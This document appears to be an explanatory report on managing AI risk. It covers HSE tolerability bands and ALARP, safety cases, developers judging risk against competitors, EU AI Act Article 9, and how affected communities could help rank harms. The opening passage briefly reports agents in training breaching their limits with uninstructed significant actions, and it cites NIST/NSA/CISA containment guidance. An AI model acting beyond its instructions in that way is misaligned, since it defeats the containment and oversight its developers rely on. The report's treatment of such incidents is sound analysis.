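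Holding back a release also avoids only some of the risks. It keeps the public from misusing a new model, but the developer's own staff may go on using it, and agents can cause harm before they are released. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, covers incidents during training and testing in which agents breach the limits set for them by taking significant actions that nobody instructed them to take. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's name for AI.) The guidance, which is voluntary, recommends that developers shut down the unwanted activity, then verify and strengthen containment before they let the agents resume.

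Avoiding a risk can create others. If the council dropped its screening system, clerks would decide all 50,000 applications, and they make mistakes too. Suppose they wrongly refuse 3% of applicants in every group:

| | Wrongly refused by the system | Wrongly refused by clerks alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 second-language applicants | 400 | 150 |
| 45,000 other applicants | 600 | 1,350 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,500 |

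Dropping the system would harm 500 more households in total but 250 fewer second-language households. Dropping a system to avoid a risk is clearly right only when the alternative is better for the people at risk, and here that depends on which people the council considers.

### How much risk Britain tolerates

An organisation that neither removes nor avoids a risk has to judge whether what remains is acceptable. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has unusually explicit figures for this, expressed as one person's chance of being killed by an activity in a year. It set them out in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), after earlier work on nuclear power stations.

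| Annual chance of death | How HSE treats the risk |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | Unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

HSE calls a risk "tolerable" when people are willing to live with it for its benefits, provided somebody is controlling it properly. They don't have to consider it negligible.

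The phrase "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) gets its meaning largely from a 1949 court case about a miner killed when an unsupported section of a mine road collapsed. The court held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to help read the scans of 100,000 patients a year, and the AI's mistakes kill two of them. Each patient's risk is 1 in 50,000, which is in the middle band. A second human reader would prevent one of the deaths and cost £3 million a year. If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would reject the second reader. Under ALARP the hospital should probably pay, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit isn't grossly disproportionate. If the second reader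 cost £40 million a year, the hospital could reasonably refuse.

ALARP suits risks that cannot be eliminated because it does not require reducing them to zero. It also requires organisations to reassess a risk when a precaution becomes cheaper or a better one is invented. But HSE's risk bands cover only deaths, and they have no obvious counterpart for the council's wrongful refusals. No regulator has set a maximum annual chance of wrongly losing housing benefit, above which the system must stop.

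The bands can also make a catastrophe look minor. An AI model with a 1% chance each year of killing a million of the world's 8 billion people would give each person an annual risk of death of about 1.25 in a million, barely above the level that HSE considers broadly acceptable. Under HSE's separate test for large accidents, a chance above 1 in 5,000 a year of killing 50 or more people in a single event is intolerable. The hypothetical model's chance of disaster is 50 times that limit, and the disaster would kill 20,000 times as many people.

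A developer needs a believable probability to use either test, but experts' estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ too much to supply one. British industries where accidents are rare but terrible often rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

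Several AI developers now plan to write safety cases, but Feakins and colleagues argue that work on them doesn't follow enough of the safety case method. Much of it tries to show that a finished model is safe because tests didn't reveal dangerous behaviour. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests are only part of the evidence. The criticism applies strongly to prompt injection. If testers find no successful attack in a month, that is weak evidence that attackers won't find one in a year. A firm that hasn't given the model access to sensitive files can explain why even a new attack would do limited damage.

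### Judging risk by what competitors do

Some AI developers instead consider how much risk their model adds to what other companies have already released. OpenAI, for example, has a rule on relaxing its safeguards after a competitor's release. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models in a similar way, explicitly or implicitly. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

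Anthropic loosened its conditions for relaxing its own restrictions. In 2023 it allowed this only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic said it would then press for regulation. Google DeepMind partly tightened its commitments. In September 2025 it removed a line saying that its adoption of its framework's protocols might depend on whether others did the same, but it still allowed weaker security when a model was no more capable than poorly secured models already available.

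The companies' reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will choose whichever model is least protected, so strong safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally capable one has none. Safeguards also cost money and take time, and a developer that invests in them may lose customers to one that doesn't.

The reasoning fails for harms that grow with the number of users. Suppose two companies offer chatbots that sometimes give dangerous health advice:

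| | Users | Rate of harm | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| Company B, with strong safeguards | 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| Company B, after relaxing them | 100 million | 1 in 200,000 | 500 |

After the change, Company B's chatbot is still twice as safe as Company A's, but the total number of people harmed has risen from 200 to 600. OpenAI's rule should prevent this if OpenAI applies it carefully, because the company must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. That judgement is difficult because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a developer rarely knows exactly what a competitor's model can do or which safeguards protect it. Anthropic couldn't say for certain whether even its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold when it released the model in 2025.

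Small increases in accepted risk can also add up. If each company in turn accepts 5% more risk than the last, the accepted risk doubles after 15 steps. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline prevents this when the company chooses which risks to track, but its rule on relaxing safeguards has no fixed baseline.

Comparisons with existing products can make an industry safer if they set a minimum standard of safety for new ones. Under a European transport principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. A railway can't use this principle to justify copying the most dangerous line in the country. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

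### Article 9 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act limits how freely developers of high-risk systems can choose their own standard. Article 9(5) requires the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, to be acceptable. But Article 9(3) limits the article to risks that developers can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. On a quick reading, a developer could avoid the acceptability test by showing that a risk can't be fixed.

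The two most useful analyses of the article predate its final wording, and the paragraph numbers have since changed.

| Subject | Commission's 2021 draft | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Limit to risks that developers can reasonably mitigate or eliminate | None | Paragraph 3 |
| How different safety measures interact | Paragraph 3 | Paragraph 4 |
| Acceptable residual risk | Paragraph 4 | Paragraph 5 |
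| Testing | Paragraphs 5–7 | Paragraphs 6–8 |

The EU has postponed Article 9, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. No court has therefore had to decide how paragraphs 3 and 5 fit together.

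*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) describes Article 9 as a backup to the Act's other rules, such as those on data, human oversight and accuracy. The Act's drafters assumed that some risks would remain even if developers followed all of those rules, so Article 9 requires developers to find the remaining risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. This purpose counts against reading Article 9 as leaving out the risks that are hardest to remove, since that would make it a poor backup.

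Paragraph 3 covers any risk that a developer can reasonably mitigate *or* eliminate, so a risk can fall within the article even if some of it will always remain. Paragraph 5 also mentions measures for risks that developers can't eliminate. The article therefore covers prompt injection. The developer of a hiring tool can limit the tool's access and warn employers about the danger, and must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Most other risks that can't be eliminated are probably covered too, because a developer can nearly always reduce them a little.

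The word "reasonably" in Article 9 leaves a larger gap. Suppose a small firm's video-interview tool misinterprets speech in a rare dialect, and the only remedy is to collect new recordings for £5 million. The firm could argue that it can't *reasonably* mitigate this risk, so the risk falls outside the article and the firm needn't judge whether it is acceptable. A regulator could answer that the firm can at least warn employers not to use the tool for those applicants, which would bring the risk back within the article. But the firm's argument isn't absurd, and it is most useful to developers when the affected group is small and the remedy is expensive.

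*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argues that reasonableness should limit how far developers must reduce risks. It objects that the 2021 draft, which required them to reduce risks "as far as possible", set no stopping point. The same problem had already arisen in the regulation of medical devices. The Commission insisted that manufacturers reduce risks as far as possible without considering the cost, and rejected an "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) approach. The bodies that certify devices then complained that they no longer knew how much risk reduction was enough. Some consultants advised manufacturers to go on considering costs but to keep the calculations in a separate document.

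The same difficulty would arise with prompt injection, since a developer can always spend another month looking for attacks. Fraser and Bello y Villarino proposed that developers openly weigh the costs and benefits of further precautions and explain where they stopped, with guidance from regulators and input from the people affected. The final Act does this only in part. Paragraph 5 now requires developers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", which again doesn't mention cost. The word "reasonably" appears in paragraph 3, where it helps decide whether the article covers a risk at all. A developer that thinks a remedy is too expensive therefore has some reason to say that the article doesn't cover the risk, when it would be more informative to acknowledge the risk and explain why the remedy isn't worth the money.

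Other parts of the Act may cover a risk that Article 9 does not. Under Article 82, national authorities can order a company to deal with a system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, even if the system complies with every rule. Organisations that use high-risk systems also have duties covering some things developers can't control, such as whether staff have the training to supervise the system. But an authority can act under Article 82 only once it has learned of the danger, and a developer that has left a risk out of its assessment is unlikely to report it.

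### What people who bear the risk are owed

The Act doesn't define "acceptable", and neither does NIST. van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, propose a definition for robots that go on learning after they leave the factory. Because nobody can predict everything such robots will learn, some of their behaviour will conflict with human values. The remaining risk is acceptable, they argue, only if it meets three conditions:

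- **Limited:** there are credible limits to the harm, considering how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the effects are reversible and whether small risks could accumulate.
- **Justified:** the decision to tolerate the risk can withstand public scrutiny, including scrutiny of who bears the risk and who had the power to accept it.
- **Modifiable:** people can change the judgement when circumstances change. Children have burned themselves on playground equipment as summers have become hotter, although the equipment itself is the same.

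The second condition draws on the philosopher Behnam Taebi's 2017 distinction between social acceptance and ethical acceptability. A technology has social acceptance if people put up with it. They may do so because they know little about it or have no alternative, so their acceptance doesn't make its risks ethically acceptable. If nobody complains about the council's screening system, it may be because applicants don't know it exists and can't get housing benefit anywhere else. The distinction also weakens the case for judging risk by competitors' models, since a company's release of a model doesn't show that its risks are ethically acceptable.

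These conditions are stricter than a limit an organisation sets for itself, but they leave much undecided. Van Lier and colleagues want developers to reduce risks "as far as reasonably possible", which raises the same question about cost as Article 9. They suggest introducing robots in small steps, first in public settings and later in homes, with the option of stopping at each step. That works for harms that appear early and in small numbers, but it would work less well for discrimination that becomes visible only after thousands of decisions.

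People can't object to a risk that they don't know about. The 2021 draft of Article 9 of the EU AI Act required developers to tell the organisations using a system about its residual risks. The final article omits this requirement, although the Act still requires instructions that describe known risks. If a council uses a high-risk system to help decide applications, the instructions go to the council, not to the applicants. The council must tell applicants that it uses the system, but it doesn't have to tell them how often the system is wrong. An applicant who knew that it wrongly refused, say, 8% of people who write in a second language would have a much better reason to appeal.

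AI systems can affect people who haven't consented to their use. Someone who installs an AI browser has chosen to use it, even if few users read the warnings, but the people whose messages are in that user's inbox haven't. An applicant for housing benefit can't realistically refuse to have their claim assessed by AI. Asking everyone affected for permission would often be impractical, and one refusal could block a system that helps everyone else. An organisation that can't obtain consent could still offer an opt-out, such as letting any applicant ask for a human decision without losing their place in the queue.

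An organisation that accepts a risk based on an estimate should check whether the estimate was right. The council accepted a 2% rate of wrongful refusals, so it needs to know if the rate reaches 4%, and for whom. It could have clerks re-examine a random sample of refusals each month, including those that nobody appealed. In their guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA also ask developers to coordinate with affected parties after an incident, notify the government and share information publicly. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The complaint has some force, because developers are free to ignore these practices and victims therefore can't rely on them.

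**Compensation.** It is unclear whether people harmed by a badly managed risk could sue under Article 9 of the EU AI Act. Schuett leaves open whether the article is meant to protect individuals or only to regulate how companies organise themselves. A proposed directive on AI liability would have made it easier to sue over breaches of many of the Act's rules, but not Article 9, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not being wrongly refused a job or benefit. People in that position have to rely on appeals or discrimination law.

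The cost of full compensation is also a useful test of whether a risk was worth accepting. Suppose the screening system saves the council £2 million a year in staff time, and each of the 1,000 wrongly refused households loses £3,000. Compensating them all would cost £3 million, which is more than the system saves. The council comes out ahead only because most of those households never appeal.

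## Do developers' priorities leave out affected communities?

The council accepts a risk of wrongful refusals that falls on the applicants. Critics similarly object that AI developers in general rank the harms, while much of the harm falls on affected communities, meaning the groups who live with a system's effects whether or not they use it. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues also judged that the groups most vulnerable to AI risks were not the ones most responsible for addressing them.

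The critics argue that this split distorts the ranking. Developers may know little about the lives of the people their systems affect. Employers pay developers to make screening faster, but nobody pays them to protect the job applicants being screened. A team that has a test for weapons knowledge but none for demeaning search results will also have more to report about weapons.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* takes the viewpoint of the global South. It questions the decision of wealthy groups in the North to treat extinction as the most important risk, and urges readers to consider whose livelihood is at stake. It also argues that the usual lists of immediate harms don't capture what AI could do in poorer countries, so a developer could add discrimination to its list and still face this criticism.

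The criticism combines three claims, and evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the others:

1. **Exclusion happens.** Developers' priorities give little weight to the harms that affected communities suffer, or to what those communities think.
2. **Developer control causes it.** If somebody else did the ranking, these harms would come higher.
3. **The exclusion is unjustified.** Developers have no good enough reason for it.

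A developer can leave out a harm without leaving out the people who suffer it. A developer that tracks only biological weapons still gives housing-benefit applicants some protection, because an engineered pandemic would kill them along with everyone else, perhaps at a higher rate. Critics therefore have to argue that the developer's list omits certain harms, or that certain people have no say in what goes on it.

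### What developers write about their own models

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined model cards, the documents in which developers describe what a model is for and where it fails. They collected about 460,000 cards from Hugging Face in July 2024, used a language model to extract the risks, and removed duplicates, which left 2,863 risks. They then compared these with 869 real incidents, mostly from news reports, and with 967 risks that researchers had identified.

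| Kind of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and limitations of the system | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use, such as fraud | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

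Discrimination was the most common subject in developers' risk sections, and it made up a larger share of their mentions than of the incidents. About a quarter of all the risks concerned unfair discrimination or misrepresentation, and another 8% concerned models that work less well for some groups. These figures don't fit the simplest version of the criticism, that developers ignore discrimination.

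Developers focus much less than researchers on AI's wider effects on society. Socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18% of the risks on researchers' lists, about ten times their share among developers. Developers hardly mentioned growing inequality or worse jobs. These harms also made up a much larger share of researchers' lists than of the incident database, but Rao and colleagues point out that such harms develop slowly and are hard to trace, so they seldom make the news.

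Mentioning a risk takes a developer little effort, though. Only 14% of the cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no substance, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged. Many of the rest were vague, such as a warning that the model "makes mistakes". A developer who writes that a model may be biased has warned users, but hasn't necessarily tested the model or fixed anything.

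A company's model cards may also list only some of the risks it tracks internally, and Rao and colleagues had no access to internal lists. Because anyone can post a model on Hugging Face, the results are weak evidence about the few companies that write frontier safety frameworks. The comparison also left out the views of affected communities, which the researchers list among the missing perspectives. The catalogue can therefore be used to compare developers with academics and journalists, but not with the people their models harm.

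### What safety researchers study

Developers also get many of their ideas and tests from published research. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) looked for anti-Black harm in 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025.

A language model classified each paper from its title and abstract. "Safety" meant work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, including work to prevent misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. "Ethics" meant work on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

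| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Use automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Include studies of people | 1% | 11% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 | 77 papers |

Only eight safety papers mentioned race at all, and six of those mentioned it only as an attribute in a dataset.

The definitions partly produce this result. Under the study's rules, a paper on social bias in a language model counts as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a problem of frontier safety. The rules therefore exclude most papers about racist chatbots from the safety group before anyone counts how many safety papers mention race. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and offer three measures that they consider independent of the classification. But one of these, how often safety papers mention race, isn't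 really independent, because the definitions determine which papers count as safety papers.

The other two measures are better. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers that focused on race, and only three described the racial harm as a safety problem. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of all the papers. The four machine learning conferences published 76.5% of all the papers but 12% of those on race.

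Some of the 254 papers concern harm that safety measures cause. For example, filters meant to remove toxic text can work badly for speakers of African American English. A safety team would presumably want to know this, but the researchers who found such problems presented them as ethics issues.

A paper's abstract may not mention race even if the paper tests a model for twenty kinds of harmful output, including racial abuse. Still, if safety papers named Black communities as often as ethics papers do, about 40 of them would have done so. A human check of disputed cases showed that the language model missed a few papers that named these communities, but it would have to have missed many more to explain the gap.

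The results also don't show that catastrophic risks displaced racism as a topic in safety research. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most safety papers were about understanding how models work, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended.

Silva and Oduro explain the pattern with the work of Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the well-off white man as if he represented all of humanity. On this view, people call a harm a catastrophe if it would reach him and bias if it wouldn't. The counts fit this explanation, but they would also fit if people who study race send their papers to conferences where the reviewers know the subject. Silva and Oduro conclude that severity doesn't determine what counts as a catastrophe, which may be true, but they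 didn't measure the severity of any harm.

Conference papers are only indirect evidence about developers, since university researchers write many of them. The study shows that the field that supplies developers with safety tests rarely addresses race. Learning how developers choose between harms would require research inside companies.

### How product teams choose

*Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The researchers interviewed product managers, then ran workshops where teams planned how to test their systems separately for different groups of people. Each team thought of more groups than it could test, so it had to choose which to include.

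Teams considered how severe a harm seemed, but also how easily they could get data or fix the problem, how bad the publicity would be, and which customers or markets mattered most. One participant suggested giving priority to speakers of British English, a group that technology doesn't usually serve badly, because the team could improve the system for them quickly.

Suppose a company's video-interview tool misunderstands some applicants and wrongly denies them an interview. This happens to 1% of 100,000 British English speakers and 20% of 2,000 speakers of a rare dialect, or 1,000 and 400 people respectively. The company has more customers in Britain and already has recordings of British English, so the number of people harmed, commercial interest and available data all favour testing British English first. Only the risk to each individual, which is twenty times as high for dialect speakers,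 favours starting with the dialect.

Commercial pressure was clearest in a team that built a fraud detector for money-transfer companies. Fraud specialists wanted strict checks, while the business side didn't want to flag almost every client. The team brought the two sides together, and one member said the team eventually "gave in to the commercial point of view". Nobody consulted the people whose payments the system might wrongly block.

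Many participants wanted to do better, and some asked to work with people from the affected groups, but their companies usually involved only customers and users, often just for product feedback. Privacy rules made it hard to collect data on race or dialect, so several teams considered using data from their own colleagues, though one participant pointed out that this would cover "people who type like us, talk like us".

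These teams worked before ChatGPT existed, mostly on language tools, and only seven of the ten completed the workshops. Company practices have changed since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Before 2023, many practitioners said they had never tested a system for fairness, or had done so only after a scandal. In later studies, many described regular testing procedures, and some teams looked for bias while they were still deciding what to build.

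But more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. Companies also tend to involve users only after settling the main features, and they struggle to recruit people from marginalised groups. Interviews were by far the most common method, so the findings depend heavily on what employees chose to say. People who work on fairness may notice more readily when their own projects lose out than when other people's do.

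In a more recent study, *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who were building AI agents. Each developer ranked five risks to their product and explained the order. They most often based the order on whether a risk would make the agent worse at its task (14 developers), put users off (13), cause failures once the product was in use (12) or break a regulation (11). The researchers conclude that developers dealt with risks to the product and the business before wider harms such as job losses.

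One developer gave low priority to the risk that an agent would exploit users' trust, because that was "much longer along the road map". Another said that regulation was "not really my concern". But some developers ranked a risk higher because nobody yet knew how to reduce it, which is the opposite of what the team with the British English speakers did.

A limitation of the IBM study makes developers' priorities look narrower. Before the interview, each developer chose the three principles that mattered most for their product from a list of eight that included fairness and privacy. The five risks they ranked came from those three principles, so a developer who didn't choose fairness might never have had to rank a fairness risk. Most of the products were also for business use, such as customer support, where wider harms may really be less pressing. Developers of a chatbot for teenagers might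 rank risks quite differently.

Teams sometimes give up a feature to protect the people it would affect. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) describes a development team that left photographs out of a tool because they carried "too much risk of harm" to workers, even though frontline staff wanted them. But the same research also quotes a participant who said that "we still need to drive revenue first".

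These studies support the claim that developers exclude affected communities, though in a more limited way than critics sometimes suggest. Developers know about discrimination and increasingly test for it, but they tend to leave out wider social harms, groups that bring in little business, and the opinions of people who aren't customers.

### Whether developer control is the cause

None of these studies compared how people with and without control over the product rank the same harms, so none can show that developer control causes the exclusion. The best available evidence concerns what happens when developers face different incentives.

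Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared how practitioners rank different principles, and privacy came first in all of them. They connect this with privacy law, especially in Europe. That explanation is plausible because a company can be fined for losing personal data, and it fits what the 11 IBM developers said about regulation. Developers seem to give more priority to a harm when it can cost them money. If so, a law could change the ranking even if developers still decided it.

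People who don't work for developers often leave out the same harms, which is a bigger problem for the claim. California's legislators defined catastrophe in a way that a biased benefits system could hardly ever meet. The British government told its AI institute not to focus on bias. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed didn't place discrimination among the five most severe risks, even though few of those who named an employer worked at frontier AI companies.

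The industry influenced some of these decisions. Experts deliberately built the European Code of Practice on companies' existing safety frameworks, for example. But governments have their own reasons to focus on weapons and cyberattacks, and would probably have some of the same priorities even if developers had never published a list.

Asking the public wouldn't necessarily raise discrimination in the ranking. In a 2022 survey that Deng and colleagues describe, AI practitioners were more likely than the general public to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public was more inclined to choose safety and privacy. This isn't very surprising, because most people don't belong to the minority that a given system treats badly. Those who do might answer differently, but a survey of the whole population includes too few of them to change the result.

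Developer control is therefore probably one cause of the exclusion, and business incentives are the best-supported explanation of how it has that effect. The evidence doesn't show that developer control is the main cause, or that these harms would rank much higher without it.

### Whether severe risks need a list of their own

Defenders of the short lists say that severe risks need separate treatment because developers must prepare for them in advance, with specialist tests and a level of secrecy that would be little use for studying harms in hiring. A single committee responsible for every harm might spend most of its time on the harms that produce the most complaints. Saeri and colleagues also note that some of the most severe risks, such as dangerous capabilities, involve the AI model or system itself, which is the part a developer can change.

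There is also a moral argument for putting extinction first. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* disagrees, arguing that people should need less evidence to take a danger seriously when the possible damage is greater.

This is a good defence of keeping a separate list for catastrophic harms, which need a faster response than other harms. But it doesn't excuse developers from handling the other harms properly, or settle who should decide which harms count as catastrophic. A developer can accept everything defenders say about pandemics and still set a level of bias at which it would hold back a model.

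### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics go further and say that attention to extinction distracts from harms that are already happening. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public in the United States and Britain.

One group of participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups saw headlines about immediate harms, such as bias, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated different outcomes on measures such as how likely they were or how much they would matter.

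The extinction headlines made people more worried about AI's ability to cause a catastrophe. Their rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. But concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall. In every group in the third experiment, people still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. It did not appear in the third experiment, which was larger, so it may well have been due to chance.

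These experiments are good evidence against a simple distraction effect on public opinion, at least after a single look at some headlines. Years of news coverage might have a different effect. Also, a person can be very worried about two dangers at once, but a company has to divide its engineers' time between projects.

Conference papers give some evidence of how researchers divide their time. Silva and Oduro found that safety papers grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 as the conferences grew. Safety overtook ethics without visibly shrinking it, although nobody knows how fast ethics would have grown if safety hadn't.

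Displacement is easier to see in a single institution. In Britain, for example, the government ruled out a focus on bias at its AI institute. But the institute's priorities include ordinary crimes such as fraud, so talk of extinction can't fully explain why bias was excluded.

### Whether other policies cover the remaining harms

OpenAI says its other safety work deals with harms below the threshold for its tracked list. If other developers also deal with such harms elsewhere, leaving discrimination out of a frontier safety framework is very weak evidence that a company neglects it.

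The review by Deng and colleagues partly supports this defence. Companies have created specialist jobs and oversight committees, and some have built fairness checks into product development. Critics who read only the frontier frameworks will miss these measures.

But the same review suggests that these policies are often weak. Employees described unrealistically short deadlines for evaluations, and managers who resisted the work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Some worried that their work was turning into box-ticking. Start-ups had even less time and staff for this work. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on 26 interviews with practitioners across 23 countries, concludes that teams still need more formal processes and an agreed definition of fairness for each project.

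Whether a developer has another policy matters less than what happens when that policy conflicts with a launch date. Under OpenAI's framework, a finding about biological weapons can stop a release. The evidence suggests that many fairness teams can only recommend a delay, which gives them much less influence. Developers could answer this criticism fairly easily by publishing how often a finding about bias has delayed or changed a product.

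### Whether developers are the right people to decide

Developers can also argue that they should do the ranking because they know the system and can change it. Madaio and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may not know how a system works internally, perhaps because the company treats this as a trade secret, and may overlook the component that causes the harm. Outsiders can test a system only after it has begun to affect people, unless the company gives them early access. Community groups also can't retrain the model, even when they correctly identify a problem.

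This is true, but developers can know how a model works without knowing how it affects people. The teams in the workshops lacked knowledge of these effects, and often said so. One product manager had no expertise in most of the languages that the team's system supported.

The health-care algorithm shows why both kinds of knowledge matter. Outside researchers found the harm that its manufacturer had missed, and the manufacturer then helped them test a better version. Neither the researchers nor the manufacturer could easily have found the harm and tested the new version alone.

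Being able to fix problems also doesn't give developers the right to decide which ones come first. Developers know far more about the technology, but the people it affects can say which problems are harming them. Developers have a strong case for choosing the tests and technical remedies, and for keeping some details about weapons secret, but a much weaker case for deciding alone how bad a harm is for other people or how much of it they should tolerate.

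The claim that the exclusion is unjustified is therefore partly right. Developers can justify keeping separate lists and spending more on a possible pandemic than on a biased search result, but the replies don't justify giving everyday harms no comparable commitment or failing to consult the people who suffer them. The fraud-detection team, for example, could have asked people how a blocked payment had affected them without revealing any trade secrets.

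## Giving affected communities a say in the ranking

The fraud-detection team could have asked people about blocked payments and still kept the same ranking. Participation can range from emailing comments to having the right to stop a project, and its effect on a ranking depends on how much power the organisation gives up.

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who wrote about American public policy, arranged the forms of citizen participation on a ladder with eight rungs. *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act*, by Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues, explains that the two lowest rungs only look like participation. The next three are informing, consulting and placating people, which Arnstein called tokenism. People have real power over the result only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

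For the council's screening system, five forms of participation would work like this:

| Form | What applicants can do | What the council still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Write in about a list of risks that the council has drafted | Everything, including whether to read the comments |
| Consultation | Answer the council's questions in a survey or meeting | The questions and the ranking |
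| Joint definition of harms | Add harms to the list and help decide what counts as serious | The ranking |
| Vote on priorities | Put the listed harms in order | What goes on the ballot |
| Veto | Stop the system until the council deals with a harm | Whether to fix the harm or give up the system |

Voting on the ranking gives affected communities more power than helping to write the list of harms, but they can only vote for harms that are on the list. A vote does little good if the list leaves out an important harm, such as a system wrongly refusing people who write in a second language.

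A veto isn't always the fairest form either. Second-language applicants would have good reason to veto the screening system, because clerks working alone would wrongly refuse 250 fewer of their households a year, but the clerks would also wrongly refuse 750 more of the other households. A veto lets one group decide whose harm comes first, and critics object to developers having that same power. The International Association for Public Participation, which publishes a similar scale, accepts that the right level of participation depends on the aims, the time and resources available, and how much the decision matters to people.

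### What the ACLU asked for and what NIST adopted

NIST invited comments while it was writing its AI Risk Management Framework, and two of the submissions show how much these forms can differ. Baeza-Yates, Chen and colleagues, members of a policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), commented on the first outline. Their *Comments on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework December 2021 Concept Paper* asked for requirements to engage affected communities in identifying risks, and for guidance on what to do when people disagree about how serious a risk is. It also suggested a standard way to document stakeholders' views on how much risk is acceptable.

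The ACLU (2022), an American civil liberties organisation, went further in its comments on the second draft. That draft gave affected people an "important consultative role", but the ACLU wanted them to be "key decision-makers". It also asked that people be able to opt out of an algorithmic evaluation without penalty, correct false information, contest a decision or the use of the system itself, and get a remedy if it harms them.

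The ACLU also objected to the draft's references to how much risk "society" will tolerate, because society contains groups with opposed interests, and the people with power over a system are often not the ones it puts at risk. One of its examples is an AI system for detecting benefit fraud. Building and auditing the system could cost millions, and compensating people wrongly refused benefits could cost millions more, so not using it at all might be cheaper.

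NIST's final framework, published in January 2023, asks organisations to "collect, consider, prioritize, and integrate feedback" from people outside the development team, and to have staff and procedures for regular engagement. But the feedback that teams build into a system is "adjudicated feedback", and the organisation itself adjudicates it. The framework also asks organisations to consult affected communities on risk assessments "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance".

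An earlier draft of that sentence left out the condition about risk tolerance. The condition makes the advice circular, because a council with a high tolerance for wrongful refusals can conclude that it doesn't need to ask the people it refuses, who are the most likely to say that its tolerance is too high.

NIST had a reasonable case for flexibility, since a spam filter doesn't need a community panel, but it could have kept that flexibility by linking consultation to how badly a system might hurt people. Because the framework is voluntary, the ACLU's wording would have given communities no enforceable rights. The ACLU recognised this and thought it unrealistic to expect companies to give up a profitable tool without a regulator or a binding agreement.

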